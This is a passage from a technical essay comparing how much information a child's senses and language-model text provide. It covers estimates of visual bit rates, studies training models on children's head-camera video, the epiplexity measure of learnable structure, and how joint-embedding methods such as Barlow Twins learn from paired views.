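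LeCun's 2024 figure is closer to the optic nerve's maximum rate. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply a million fibres by 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike, which gives at most 100 megabits, or 12.5 megabytes, per second for each eye. But cells fire 50 spikes per second only in response to particularly strong stimuli, and those in Koch and colleagues' study averaged between three and eight on natural movies. LeCun's lower figure is therefore the better estimate of what a child's eyes send on an ordinary day.

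The total also depends on where along the visual pathway one measures it. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the retina at a million bits per second, but the flow into layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive, at only 10,000. LeCun's 2024 calculation was about information that had reached the visual cortex. At 10,000 bits per second, a four-year-old's total would be 72 gigabytes, about 1/280 of the text in that calculation.

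### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's main subject is the throughput of human behaviour, which they estimate at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second, which is 10 bits per second at Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a competitor has to memorize which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in. One record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Some rates in their survey are higher, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, but none is above 50.

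These figures count only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would acquire less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years, and LeCun's four-year-old would have acquired 72 megabytes.

| Where | Bits per second | Total over 16,000 hours |
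|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 11,500 TB |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1,150 TB |
| One optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 720 TB |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2026 | 16 million | 115 TB |
| One human eye, scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 9 million | 63 TB |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7 TB |
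| Entering the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 GB |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 MB |

One objection to using the last row is that a brain may learn from things its owner never consciously notices. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Even if they learned the new range perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Zheng and Meister say that other statistics of natural scenes are alike all over the visual field and also take only a few bits to describe.

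Zheng and Meister's reply is weaker than the rest of their case. It covers a few broad statistics, but a child also learns what a cup looks like from behind and how a stack of blocks falls, and they don't count the bits for those. The figure of 10 bits per second is good evidence of how much people can report or act on, but it doesn't establish how much seeing changes a brain.

### From bytes to knowledge

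These totals measure the storage a signal takes up, which can be far more than its entropy, so they don't show how much there is to learn. At about one bit per character, a token of four to five characters carries four or five bits, while LeCun's two versions count 16 and 24 bits per token. At that rate, his original 20 terabytes of text would hold only 5 or 6 terabytes of unpredictable information. Similarly, an hour in the family kitchen adds 7.2 gigabytes to the visual total at the lower rate, even if the child has seen nearly all of it before.

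Comparing entropy would not answer the question either, because 16,000 hours of television static would have plenty of entropy and almost nothing to learn. Comparing how much can be learned from sight and from text would require an estimate of the learnable structure, or epiplexity, in each, which LeCun doesn't give.

The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that a child's knowledge has to come largely from something other than the volume of language. The home recordings used in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 697 utterances an hour, including the child's own. Over 16,000 hours, this makes about 11 million utterances. Even at ten words each, a four-year-old would have heard or spoken some 110 million words, while a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read well over 100,000 times as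 much. Visual input is big enough to be a candidate for the source of the child's knowledge. Other candidates are hearing and touch, the child's own actions, and whatever evolution has built in. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so visual input can't be indispensable for that.

### Models trained on a child's recordings

Researchers can test what visual experience teaches by training models on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. Most of this video comes from two collections. SAYCam has about 472 hours from three children, according to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026). BabyView is newer and still growing, with 2,701 hours from 51 children in its 2026 release.

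*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reported that models trained on one child's video learned to tell categories of objects apart without built-in knowledge of them. The models also recognized new examples of those categories. The paper added that their representations did not strictly correspond to abstract categories. Orhan and Lake continued this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023).

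Vong and colleagues added words to the training data in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a model on 60 hours of one child's video to give each frame and the words spoken at that moment similar representations. According to Frank and colleagues, the model could then match words to pictures, both in labelled frames from the same child and in photographs of objects it had never seen. Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with data from two more children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025). The models could again match words to pictures, but accuracy varied between children.

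Frank and colleagues scaled the method up to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their test covers 60 common objects and gives the model a word and four photographs, one of which matches, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 81.6%, but its visual half had already been trained on about 1.7 billion selected internet images. Models whose visual half had learned only from BabyView did far worse, even on a test made from the children's own videos, which should have favoured them. They still beat chance when they had enough data.

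In the same study, another AI model classified the words as referring to something visible in only 10% of the pairs of frame and utterance. Comparison with human ratings suggests that the true share is nearer 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on that 10% alone, its score rose to 88.8%, and when they trained on the other 90%, accuracy fell dramatically. Most of the data was therefore useless for learning these words, or slightly harmful, even though every pair would add to a count of bytes.

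Physical understanding seems to need less data. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The model is given all of the first frame and 10% of the second, and predicts the rest of the second. The first frame shows what everything in view looks like, so the model can use the few visible patches of the second to infer how the camera and the objects have moved. After training, they test the model by altering its input and comparing the predictions. To find the outline of an object, for example, they shift one small patch of it and check which other pixels move with it in the prediction.

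After training on 868 hours of BabyView video, the model could judge which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, given two images taken from slightly different positions. It scored close to 100% on most kinds of short clips in which a hand moves one or two objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, less than 1% of the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation, did about as well on most tasks.

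The training objective mattered as much as the recordings. V-JEPA 2, the successor to LeCun's V-JEPA, also came close to 100% on the hand clips after its usual training on internet video, but not after training on BabyView. Aw and colleagues' own design did substantially worse when they hid equal shares of both frames. Their model doesn't learn the names or categories of things, and it can't keep track of an object that disappears for a while. The researchers also had to supply the procedures for querying it, which they compare to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain.

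Less information per frame can even help a model learn. Newborns see blurred images with little colour. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* by training models on video that starts grey and blurred and gradually gains colour and sharpness. A training scheme based on this idea beat standard self-supervised training at recognizing objects and judging depth, including when the video came from infants' head cameras.

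These experiments are still much shorter than a child's experience, since even 2,441 hours is only 15% of 16,000. Children also learn on a different schedule from the models. One-year-olds have been awake for longer than Frank and colleagues' recordings last, yet they know few of the test words. They then improve much more steeply than the models do as data increases. Closer comparisons will need tests that suit both children and models. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts ten tests from an existing set of measures for young children, covering spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary.

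### What the child does

A child can also learn by acting, which can reveal causes that watching can't. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever a parent stands by the wall at dusk. A child who only watches can't tell whether the switch or the darkness turns it on, but can find out by flipping the switch at noon. LeCun includes interaction in his 2024 conclusion, and he told Fridman that a world model should predict the results of an action. Neither of his calculations includes actions, but counting them would add little data. At Zheng and Meister's rate, four years of a child's choices would add only 72 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the visual input that those choices help select.

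Head-camera video captures part of this. It shows the view swinging when a child turns and the child's hands reaching for something, but not the intention to turn or reach, so a model has to infer from the pixels what the child already knew. Aw and colleagues use their shifted patches as a simple substitute for real actions. They suggest that a future model could learn to choose such actions, and that researchers could compare its choices with the head and hand movements in BabyView.

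## How much of the data is structure that a model can learn?

A novel of half a million characters, at about one bit per character, has roughly the same entropy as a record of half a million coin tosses, but a model can learn a good deal about language from the novel and nothing from the tosses. Redundancy distinguishes the two, because the tosses have none. However, a constant sequence is fully redundant, and a model can learn only one fact from it. A measure of learnable structure therefore has to be low for both noise and repetition.

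### Predictive information

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) defined an earlier measure, predictive information, as the information that the past of a sequence carries about its future. Chen and colleagues used the same measure when they compared the two halves of a text. Predictive information is zero for both a sequence of fair coin flips and a constant sequence, as a measure of structure should be.

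Predictive information keeps growing with the length of the sequence if the observer has to learn the source from the data. If a coin's bias is unknown, for example, early tosses carry information about later ones because they help to estimate the bias. For a source with K unknown parameters and a long future, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ n, where n is the number of observations. For the coin, this is roughly 5 bits after a thousand tosses and 10 after a million. The growth can be faster, as a power of the length, if the source keeps revealing new structure. Hilberg proposed this kind of growth for text.

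But entropy and redundancy measure what an observer with unlimited computing power could predict. The pseudorandom number generators used in encryption stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a gigabyte, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits and its redundancy is practically 100%. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, find the one that matches the start of the string, and predict the rest. Any real model would do no better than guess, so in Barlow's terms all the redundancy stays hidden.

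### A code in two parts, with a time limit

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the observer's computation. They start from a two-part code, a way of sending a dataset in which the sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the data. A more detailed model takes more bits to describe, but the data then takes fewer bits to encode. The shortest code therefore includes a regularity in the model only if this saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the model's description.

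In the table source from the first section, a fixed table determines the last ten symbols of each block of twenty. Suppose the model predicts each block separately. Each block then takes 20 bits without the table and 10 bits with it, but the sender first has to send the table, which takes 10,240 bits. Sending the table therefore shortens the total only if the dataset has more than 1,024 blocks. The shortest code for a larger dataset contains 10,240 bits of structure, while the shortest code for a smaller one treats every symbol as noise.

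Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within a time limit T. Such a program P has to give the probability of any possible dataset and also be able to generate samples. Let |P| be its length in bits, and let E be the average over the datasets X that the source could produce. The best program is

P* = the program within the time limit that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

If two programs tie, the shorter one counts. The two parts of the code then give the two definitions:

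S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the structure that the observer can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that still looks random.

Random and repetitive data both have low epiplexity. For n fair coin tosses, the best program is a very short one that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity S_T is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy H_T is about n bits. For a sequence that alternates A and B, a very short program predicts everything after the first symbol, so both quantities are small. Finzi and colleagues also prove that pseudorandom output, like the coin tosses, has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and nearly constant epiplexity for any observer whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input length. Its Shannon entropy, however, is only the length of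 the seed.

Proving that some source has high epiplexity is much harder. Finzi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound guarantees very little structure, so the argument that real data contains a lot of it depends on experiments.

### Simple rules, complicated models

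Some of these experiments use cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is on or off, and all the cells update at once by a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so it takes eight bits to specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

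Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models learned almost at once, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 produces chaos, and the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and there was hardly any epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss (the average penalty) fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generated the data doesn't determine how much a limited observer can learn from that data.

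How much structure rule 54 has for an observer depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with enough can apply the rule repeatedly, but one with less can predict better by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. To test this, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out intermediate rows first. As the compute budget grew, the epiplexity measured with the direct models rose. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models gave a shorter code and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual because natural data seldom has a simple rule that a model could learn on a practical budget.

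A model may also need methods that the generating program never used. In another experiment, a random table gave the probabilities of moving from each of eight symbols to the next. The models saw all, part or none of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. They could look up the probabilities that were visible but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when they saw part of the table and had to do both, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimating.

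### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. The space needed to store a network's weights would greatly overstate what it has learned, since a large network can have billions of weights even after very little training. Finzi and colleagues therefore use the training run to estimate the length of a shorter description of the network.

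Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, and both then train on that piece. They repeat this to the end of the dataset, always keeping the two networks identical. The total cost is the area under the training loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. If the receiver had owned the trained network from the start, the data alone would have cost its final loss on every piece. The difference is an estimate of the information in the network:

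S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph, this quantity is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. An ideal learner that estimates the two-symbol chain's single parameter would accumulate only about 15 bits over a billion symbols.

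This method, prequential coding, is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and no proof shows that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. Requential coding, a more rigorous alternative, trains a student network on synthetic data from a teacher network. The sender only has to send bits where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, and together those bits explicitly describe the student. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long to compute. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but in Finzi and colleagues' tests both methods ranked datasets similarly.

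A scaling law turns this area into a formula. As a network trains on more data, its loss often falls as a power of the number of tokens. For a very large network, the loss after D tokens is

L(D) = E + (D₀/D)^β

E is now the loss that no amount of data removes, and D₀ and β are constants fitted to each kind of data, with β between 0 and 1. (This β is not the exponent in Hilberg's law.) A small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly for a long time. The area above the final loss is

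S = ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du

The first term integrates to D₀^β D^(1−β)/(1−β), and the second to D₀^β D^(1−β). Subtracting them gives

S = (β/(1−β)) D₀^β D^(1−β)

The training length still has to be chosen to make the whole code as short as possible. Training slightly longer lowers the loss by a small amount, which enlarges the area by that amount times the number of training tokens so far. It also shortens the encoded dataset by the same amount times the number of tokens in the dataset. Longer training therefore shortens the whole code until the number of training tokens equals the number of tokens in the dataset, so D in the formula is the size of the dataset.

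For language, Finzi and colleagues take β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens from the scaling law for Chinchilla. A dataset of a trillion tokens then has an epiplexity of

(0.285/0.715) × (1.49 × 10⁹)^0.285 × (10¹²)^0.715 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰ nats

At 1.44 bits per nat, the structure comes to about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. With E = 1.69 nats per token, the time-bounded entropy, which is the detail that even a very large model could not predict, is about 2.7 trillion bits. On this estimate, about 3% of the information in the text is structure.

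### Text has more structure per token than images or video

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding and models of up to 160 million parameters to compare three datasets of 5 billion tokens each, under a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs). (One figure caption gives 1 billion, but the main text and appendix give 5 billion.) The web pages of OpenWebText had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then the small images of CIFAR-5M. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

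The comparison is narrow. Each text token was a single character, and each image token was one pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale picture, which leaves out colour and most fine shapes. A generative model trained on a much smaller set of photographs produced the pictures in CIFAR-5M, so they may also lack structure that a camera would record.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate the epiplexity of a trillion tokens at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Language again had by far the highest epiplexity, and images made of raw pixels had the lowest. The values in the table are calculated from their constants using the formula above, which assumes unlimited compute.

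| Data, 10¹² tokens | β | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Unpredictable bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Images, 32 × 32 VQ tokens | 0.560 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Images, 16 × 16 VQ tokens | 0.441 | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 VQ tokens | 0.718 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

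VQ stands for vector quantization, in which a separate network replaces pieces of an image with codes from a fixed list and discards fine detail. Quantization nearly triples the estimate for images of 32 by 32 tokens and more than quadruples it for 16 by 16. Finzi and colleagues suggest this is because it lets the model focus on the meaning of the picture. The estimates leave out what the quantizing network learned about images, so they may understate the structure.

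Video has about half the epiplexity of images with the same number of tokens per frame, and much less entropy. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy over time. Most of a new frame repeats the one before, so a video token often adds no unpredictable information and no new structure for a model to learn.

All of these figures are per token, which favours text. A trillion pixels is less than six hours of 1080p video, while a trillion tokens of text would take a person 17,000 years to read at the speed LeCun assumed in 2024. By the same formula, about 120 trillion pixels in 32-by-32 images would have as much epiplexity as a trillion tokens of text. That is a long extrapolation, and the frames of a film resemble one another far more than separate photographs do. Still, a camera can record pixels much faster than people can write, so we can't tell from the per-token ranking how much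 structure the available video contains.

### Does more structure transfer better?

A high score would matter more if the learned structure also helped with tasks outside the training data. Chess allows a clean test because the same games can be written in two orders. Finzi and colleagues trained models on games with the moves listed before the final position, and on games with the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is simple bookkeeping, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder.

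Shannon's theory gives the position-first order and its reverse the same total entropy, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). With a small compute budget, the models' results were also about the same for both orders. With a larger budget, the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. Games in this order were harder to predict, but the models learned more from them, probably because they needed a better representation of the board.

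Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned a model from each order on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The improvement on only one task fits their warning that epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of what that structure is about. It would include all 10,240 bits of the random table, although the table is useless for anything else.

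The original evidence from ordinary text was also limited. It showed that an existing method for choosing training data, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), happened to raise epiplexity and also improved results on other tasks. In August 2026, a group that included two of the people who wrote the original paper called the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested". In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on average on seven unrelated tests, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five data points, the correlation is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

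Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to choose data during training. Their method fits a scaling law to each kind of text and draws more from the kinds that should add most to the area under the curve. On ten tests, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 43.3% on average, against 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with no selection. At 124 million parameters, the lead over ADO shrank to 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gains are small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

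Su and colleagues then trained a text generator to produce text that would raise the epiplexity of another model's training data. That second model averaged 73.9 on a set of language tests before this extra training and 76.7 afterwards. But synthetic text from an unmodified generator had already raised the average to 76.0, so most of the improvement didn't depend on epiplexity. The extra training also made the model worse at predicting real web text. Su and colleagues call these results preliminary because their models were small and they maximized a stand-in for epiplexity rather than epiplexity itself.

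In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) tested synthetic data that contains no language. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates streams of abstract symbols. They trained tiny transformers on the streams before training them on text or code, and kept a new version of the program only if it improved the later predictions. Training first on streams from the resulting programs lowered prediction error on three of four datasets and made no difference on the fourth, compared with skipping this step. Streams from existing hand-designed generators gave no improvement on three of the four. Structure learned from abstract symbols can therefore help with language, though not every kind of structure does.

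How much structure a model can learn from a dataset can also depend on the model's size. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) studied systems in which one model generates problems and another learns to solve them. As solver size increased, the learnable information in the problems first rose and then fell. A larger solver can find patterns that a smaller one misses, but once the solver is large enough, the problems may be too easy for it to learn much from them.

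### How far this contradicts LeCun

LeCun claimed that models learn more concepts from more redundant data. These measurements contradict that claim as a general rule. Finzi and colleagues found less structure in a token of video than in a token of an image, and attributed this to redundancy. The two chess datasets contain the same games with the same total entropy, but the models learned different amounts from them. Text, which LeCun considered the less redundant kind of data, had the most structure per token.

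The results are weaker evidence about LeCun's conclusion that a machine should learn from sensory data, because every estimate for images and video comes from a model that predicts pixels or image tokens. LeCun blames that objective for the trouble with video and prefers latent prediction. The higher scores for VQ tokens give his view some support, since discarding detail before training allowed the models to find more structure, but those scores were still far below the scores for text.

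The measurements do not extend easily to latent prediction, because the estimate needs a loss that counts the bits required to recover the data. A latent predictor's error is a distance between representations, which depends on how the encoder scales them. A collapsed encoder would bring that error to zero without learning anything. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also points out that neither of Finzi and colleagues' estimators naturally provides a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute and could train a representation directly.

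### Copied documents

Web pages often appear many times in a training set, which makes the set more redundant without adding anything new. At one bit per character, English is 79% redundant. If every document appears twice, an ideal predictor that remembers everything needs almost no bits for the second copy, so the average falls to half a bit per character and the redundancy rises to 89%. Epiplexity increases only by the few bits needed to specify that documents repeat.

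When a model trains on a document again, its loss may fall because it has memorized the wording, and the loss-curve estimate, which uses the area under the curve, counts that fall as structure. Finzi and colleagues avoided this problem in nearly all of their experiments by using each piece of data only once. Su and colleagues compared only the five largest parts of their text collection, because the smaller ones would have required several passes. Counting copies as new text would also distort the scaling-law estimate. If half the tokens in a trillion-token dataset were copies, the formula would overstate the epiplexity by about 64%.

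Experiments on real training sets support the distinction between redundancy and structure. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) reports that removing repeated passages from common datasets produced models that reproduced their training text far less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022) found that repeating even a small part of the data many times could make a model perform like a much smaller one. Memorizing the repeated part seemed to take up capacity the model would otherwise have used for general patterns.

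*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that a few passes over a whole dataset were almost as useful as the same amount of new text, but that further passes helped less and less. One explanation, based on epiplexity, is that a model doesn't extract all the structure in one pass. Another pass gives it more computation to find what it missed, up to a limit set by the amount of distinct text. That limit matters more now because developers are running short of new text and, as Su and colleagues note, training at scale increasingly requires several passes over the same data.

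## How do two views of the same thing teach a model what they share?

Copying a document makes a dataset more redundant but teaches a model almost nothing. Joint-embedding methods also use two copies of each input, called views, but first alter each copy at random. The model learns to represent what the views still have in common, so researchers determine much of the redundancy it learns from when they choose the alterations.

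### From two views to a loss

In *Barlow Twins* (2021), Zbontar, Jing, LeCun and colleagues give a typical recipe. They cut two random crops from each photograph and resize both to 224 by 224 pixels. They also randomly mirror the crops, shift their colours, turn them grey, blur them or invert their brighter tones. An encoder turns each crop into a representation of 2,048 numbers, and a second network, the projector, turns that into an embedding of 8,192 numbers. The loss compares the two crops' embeddings, while later tasks use the representations.

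Every joint-embedding method also needs some way to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every photograph.

Contrastive methods use a matching test. The model sees one view, v₁, and K candidates, which are the other view of the same photograph and K − 1 views of other photographs. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −E[log₂ (exp h(v₁, v₂) / Σⱼ exp h(v₁, v₂ⱼ))]

Here v₂ is the correct candidate, the sum runs over all K candidates, and h is a score that is high when two embeddings are similar. The fraction is the probability the model gives the correct candidate. InfoNCE is therefore the same −log₂ p penalty as in next-token prediction, with a batch of photographs in place of the vocabulary. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is log₂ K, the same as assigning equal probability to every candidate.

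The improvement over guessing also gives a lower bound on what the views share, as Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, explain:

I(v₁;v₂) ≥ log₂ K − L

With 4,096 candidates this bound can never exceed 12 bits, however much the views share.

Barlow Twins doesn't compare a photograph with others. For each batch, it computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between feature i in the embeddings of the first views and feature j in the embeddings of the second. The loss is

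L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is zero when every feature is perfectly correlated across the two views. A constant feature can't achieve this, because it has no correlation with anything. The second sum is zero when different features are uncorrelated, so minimizing it stops the network from repeating one useful feature 8,192 times.

Zbontar and colleagues found that λ = 0.005 worked best. Even with this small weight, the second sum can outweigh the first because the matrix has only 8,192 entries on its diagonal and about 67 million off it. If all the features were identical, the second sum would add about 335,000 to the loss, whereas the first would add only 8,192 if the views were completely uncorrelated.

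Both terms matter in practice. Zbontar and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and then trained a linear classifier on the model's representations. The classifier's accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss and 57.3% with only the first sum. With only the second sum, it was 0.1%, the same as guessing, because nothing tied the features to what the two crops have in common.

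SimSiam prevents collapse by adding a small predictor to one branch and treating the other branch's output as a fixed target during each update. A more recent method pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, which prevents them from collapsing to a single point. In *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, Domb (2026) argues that this shape approximates the most even spread of predictions possible, a sensible choice when the later task is unknown.

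### One redundancy to keep and one to remove

Barlow Twins takes its name from Horace Barlow's 1961 hypothesis that the senses recode their input to make it less redundant. The method removes redundancy between the features of an embedding but keeps the redundancy between two views of a photograph, because it would learn nothing from views that had nothing in common.

Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, show how these two aims fit together. In their method, the network turns each view into a code of 256 bits, and the aim is to maximize the mutual information between the codes Z₁ and Z₂:

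I(Z₁;Z₂) = H(Z₁) − H(Z₁|Z₂)

Agreement between the views lowers the last term. Variety among photographs and independence among bits raise H(Z₁). If two of the 256 bits always match, the code can carry at most 255 bits of information, and the two codes can share no more than that. Removing redundancy within a code therefore makes room for more of the information that both views contain.

An example with three independent fair bits, s, n₁ and n₂, shows what training keeps. The views are

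x₁ = (s, n₁) and x₂ = (s, n₂)

Each view has an entropy of two bits, and they share one bit, s. In a contrastive test with 4,096 candidates, about half of the wrong candidates have the same s as the correct one. An encoder that keeps s can narrow the candidates to about 2,048, which lowers the loss from 12 bits to 11, a drop equal to the one bit the views share. Also keeping n₁ doesn't narrow them further, because n₁ is unrelated to x₂.

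In Barlow Twins, a two-feature embedding could use one feature for s and the other for the noise bit of its own view. The noise feature is uncorrelated across views, so the loss is 1. If both features hold s instead, the loss is only 2λ, or 0.01, even though the second feature adds no information.

A contrastive encoder can keep n₁, since the scoring function doesn't have to depend on it. Tian and colleagues call an encoder sufficient if it keeps everything the views share, and minimal if it also keeps as little else as possible. A minimal encoder discards n₁, so if the label equals n₁, a classifier given only s is right half the time, although x₁ contains the answer.

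### Digits on a photograph

Tian and colleagues tested this with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. The videos varied in three factors: the digit, its position and the background. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a later frame in which they kept some factors the same and changed the rest at random. They then tried to read all three factors from the learned representation. There were ten digits and ten types of background, so random guesses about either would be wrong 90% of the time.

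| What the views shared | Errors on the digit | Errors on the background | Error in the digit's position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Training with labels, for comparison | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the views shared one factor, the model learned that factor and little about the others, much as in the two-bit example. But a model does not always learn every factor the views share. When they shared all three, the model learned the background and almost nothing about the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains more bits and is enough to pass the matching test.

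### Colour and flowers

In ordinary photographs, colour can act as n₁. The standard recipe shifts the colours of each view separately, so the views no longer share the original colours. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour shifts left less information about an image's colours in the representations, and that classifiers trained on those representations were worse at recognizing flowers and food.

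Leaving the colours alone causes another problem, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. A model could match them by colour without learning anything about shape or texture, just as Tian and colleagues' model relied on the background. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces arbitrary colour shifts with realistic changes of lighting. It recolours each photograph as though the light came from a glowing body at a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, roughly the range from a warm lamp to a blue sky. The model learns to disregard the colour of the light but can still use the colour of a petal. Being able to use colour probably weakens what the model learns about shape, so Zini and colleagues also combined its representation with one from standard training. This improved accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks, which suggests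 that each representation contained information that the other lacked.

The best alterations can be specific to the subject of the images. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained small networks with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species. With only cropping and mirroring, the representations gave 3.70% accuracy at identifying species in test photographs. The best recipe added colour shifts, fewer colour levels, and geometric changes such as rotation. It reached 10.35%, close to the 10.61% of a network trained with species labels but only cropping and mirroring. Adding greyscale to that recipe lowered accuracy to 9.83%, and adding blur lowered it to 8.76%. Blur may have done more damage because it hides the veins and texture of leaves. Colour matters for identifying plants, but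 the best recipe still included some variation in it.

### When agreement is enough

Several theorems say when this kind of training keeps what a later task needs. They rest on a condition known as multi-view redundancy, which is that each view alone predicts the label almost as well as both together. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, measure how far a pair of views falls short of this. For the first view the shortfall is

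ε₁ = E[(E[Y|X₁] − E[Y|X₁, X₂])²]

where Y is the label, and ε₂ is the same quantity for the second view. They then consider an indirect way to predict the label, which is to infer the second view from the first and predict the label from the inferred view:

μ(x₁) = E[E[Y|X₂] | X₁ = x₁]

The mean squared error of this method, measured against the best prediction from both views, is at most (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². If each view alone is nearly sufficient, the method predicts almost as well as using both views together.

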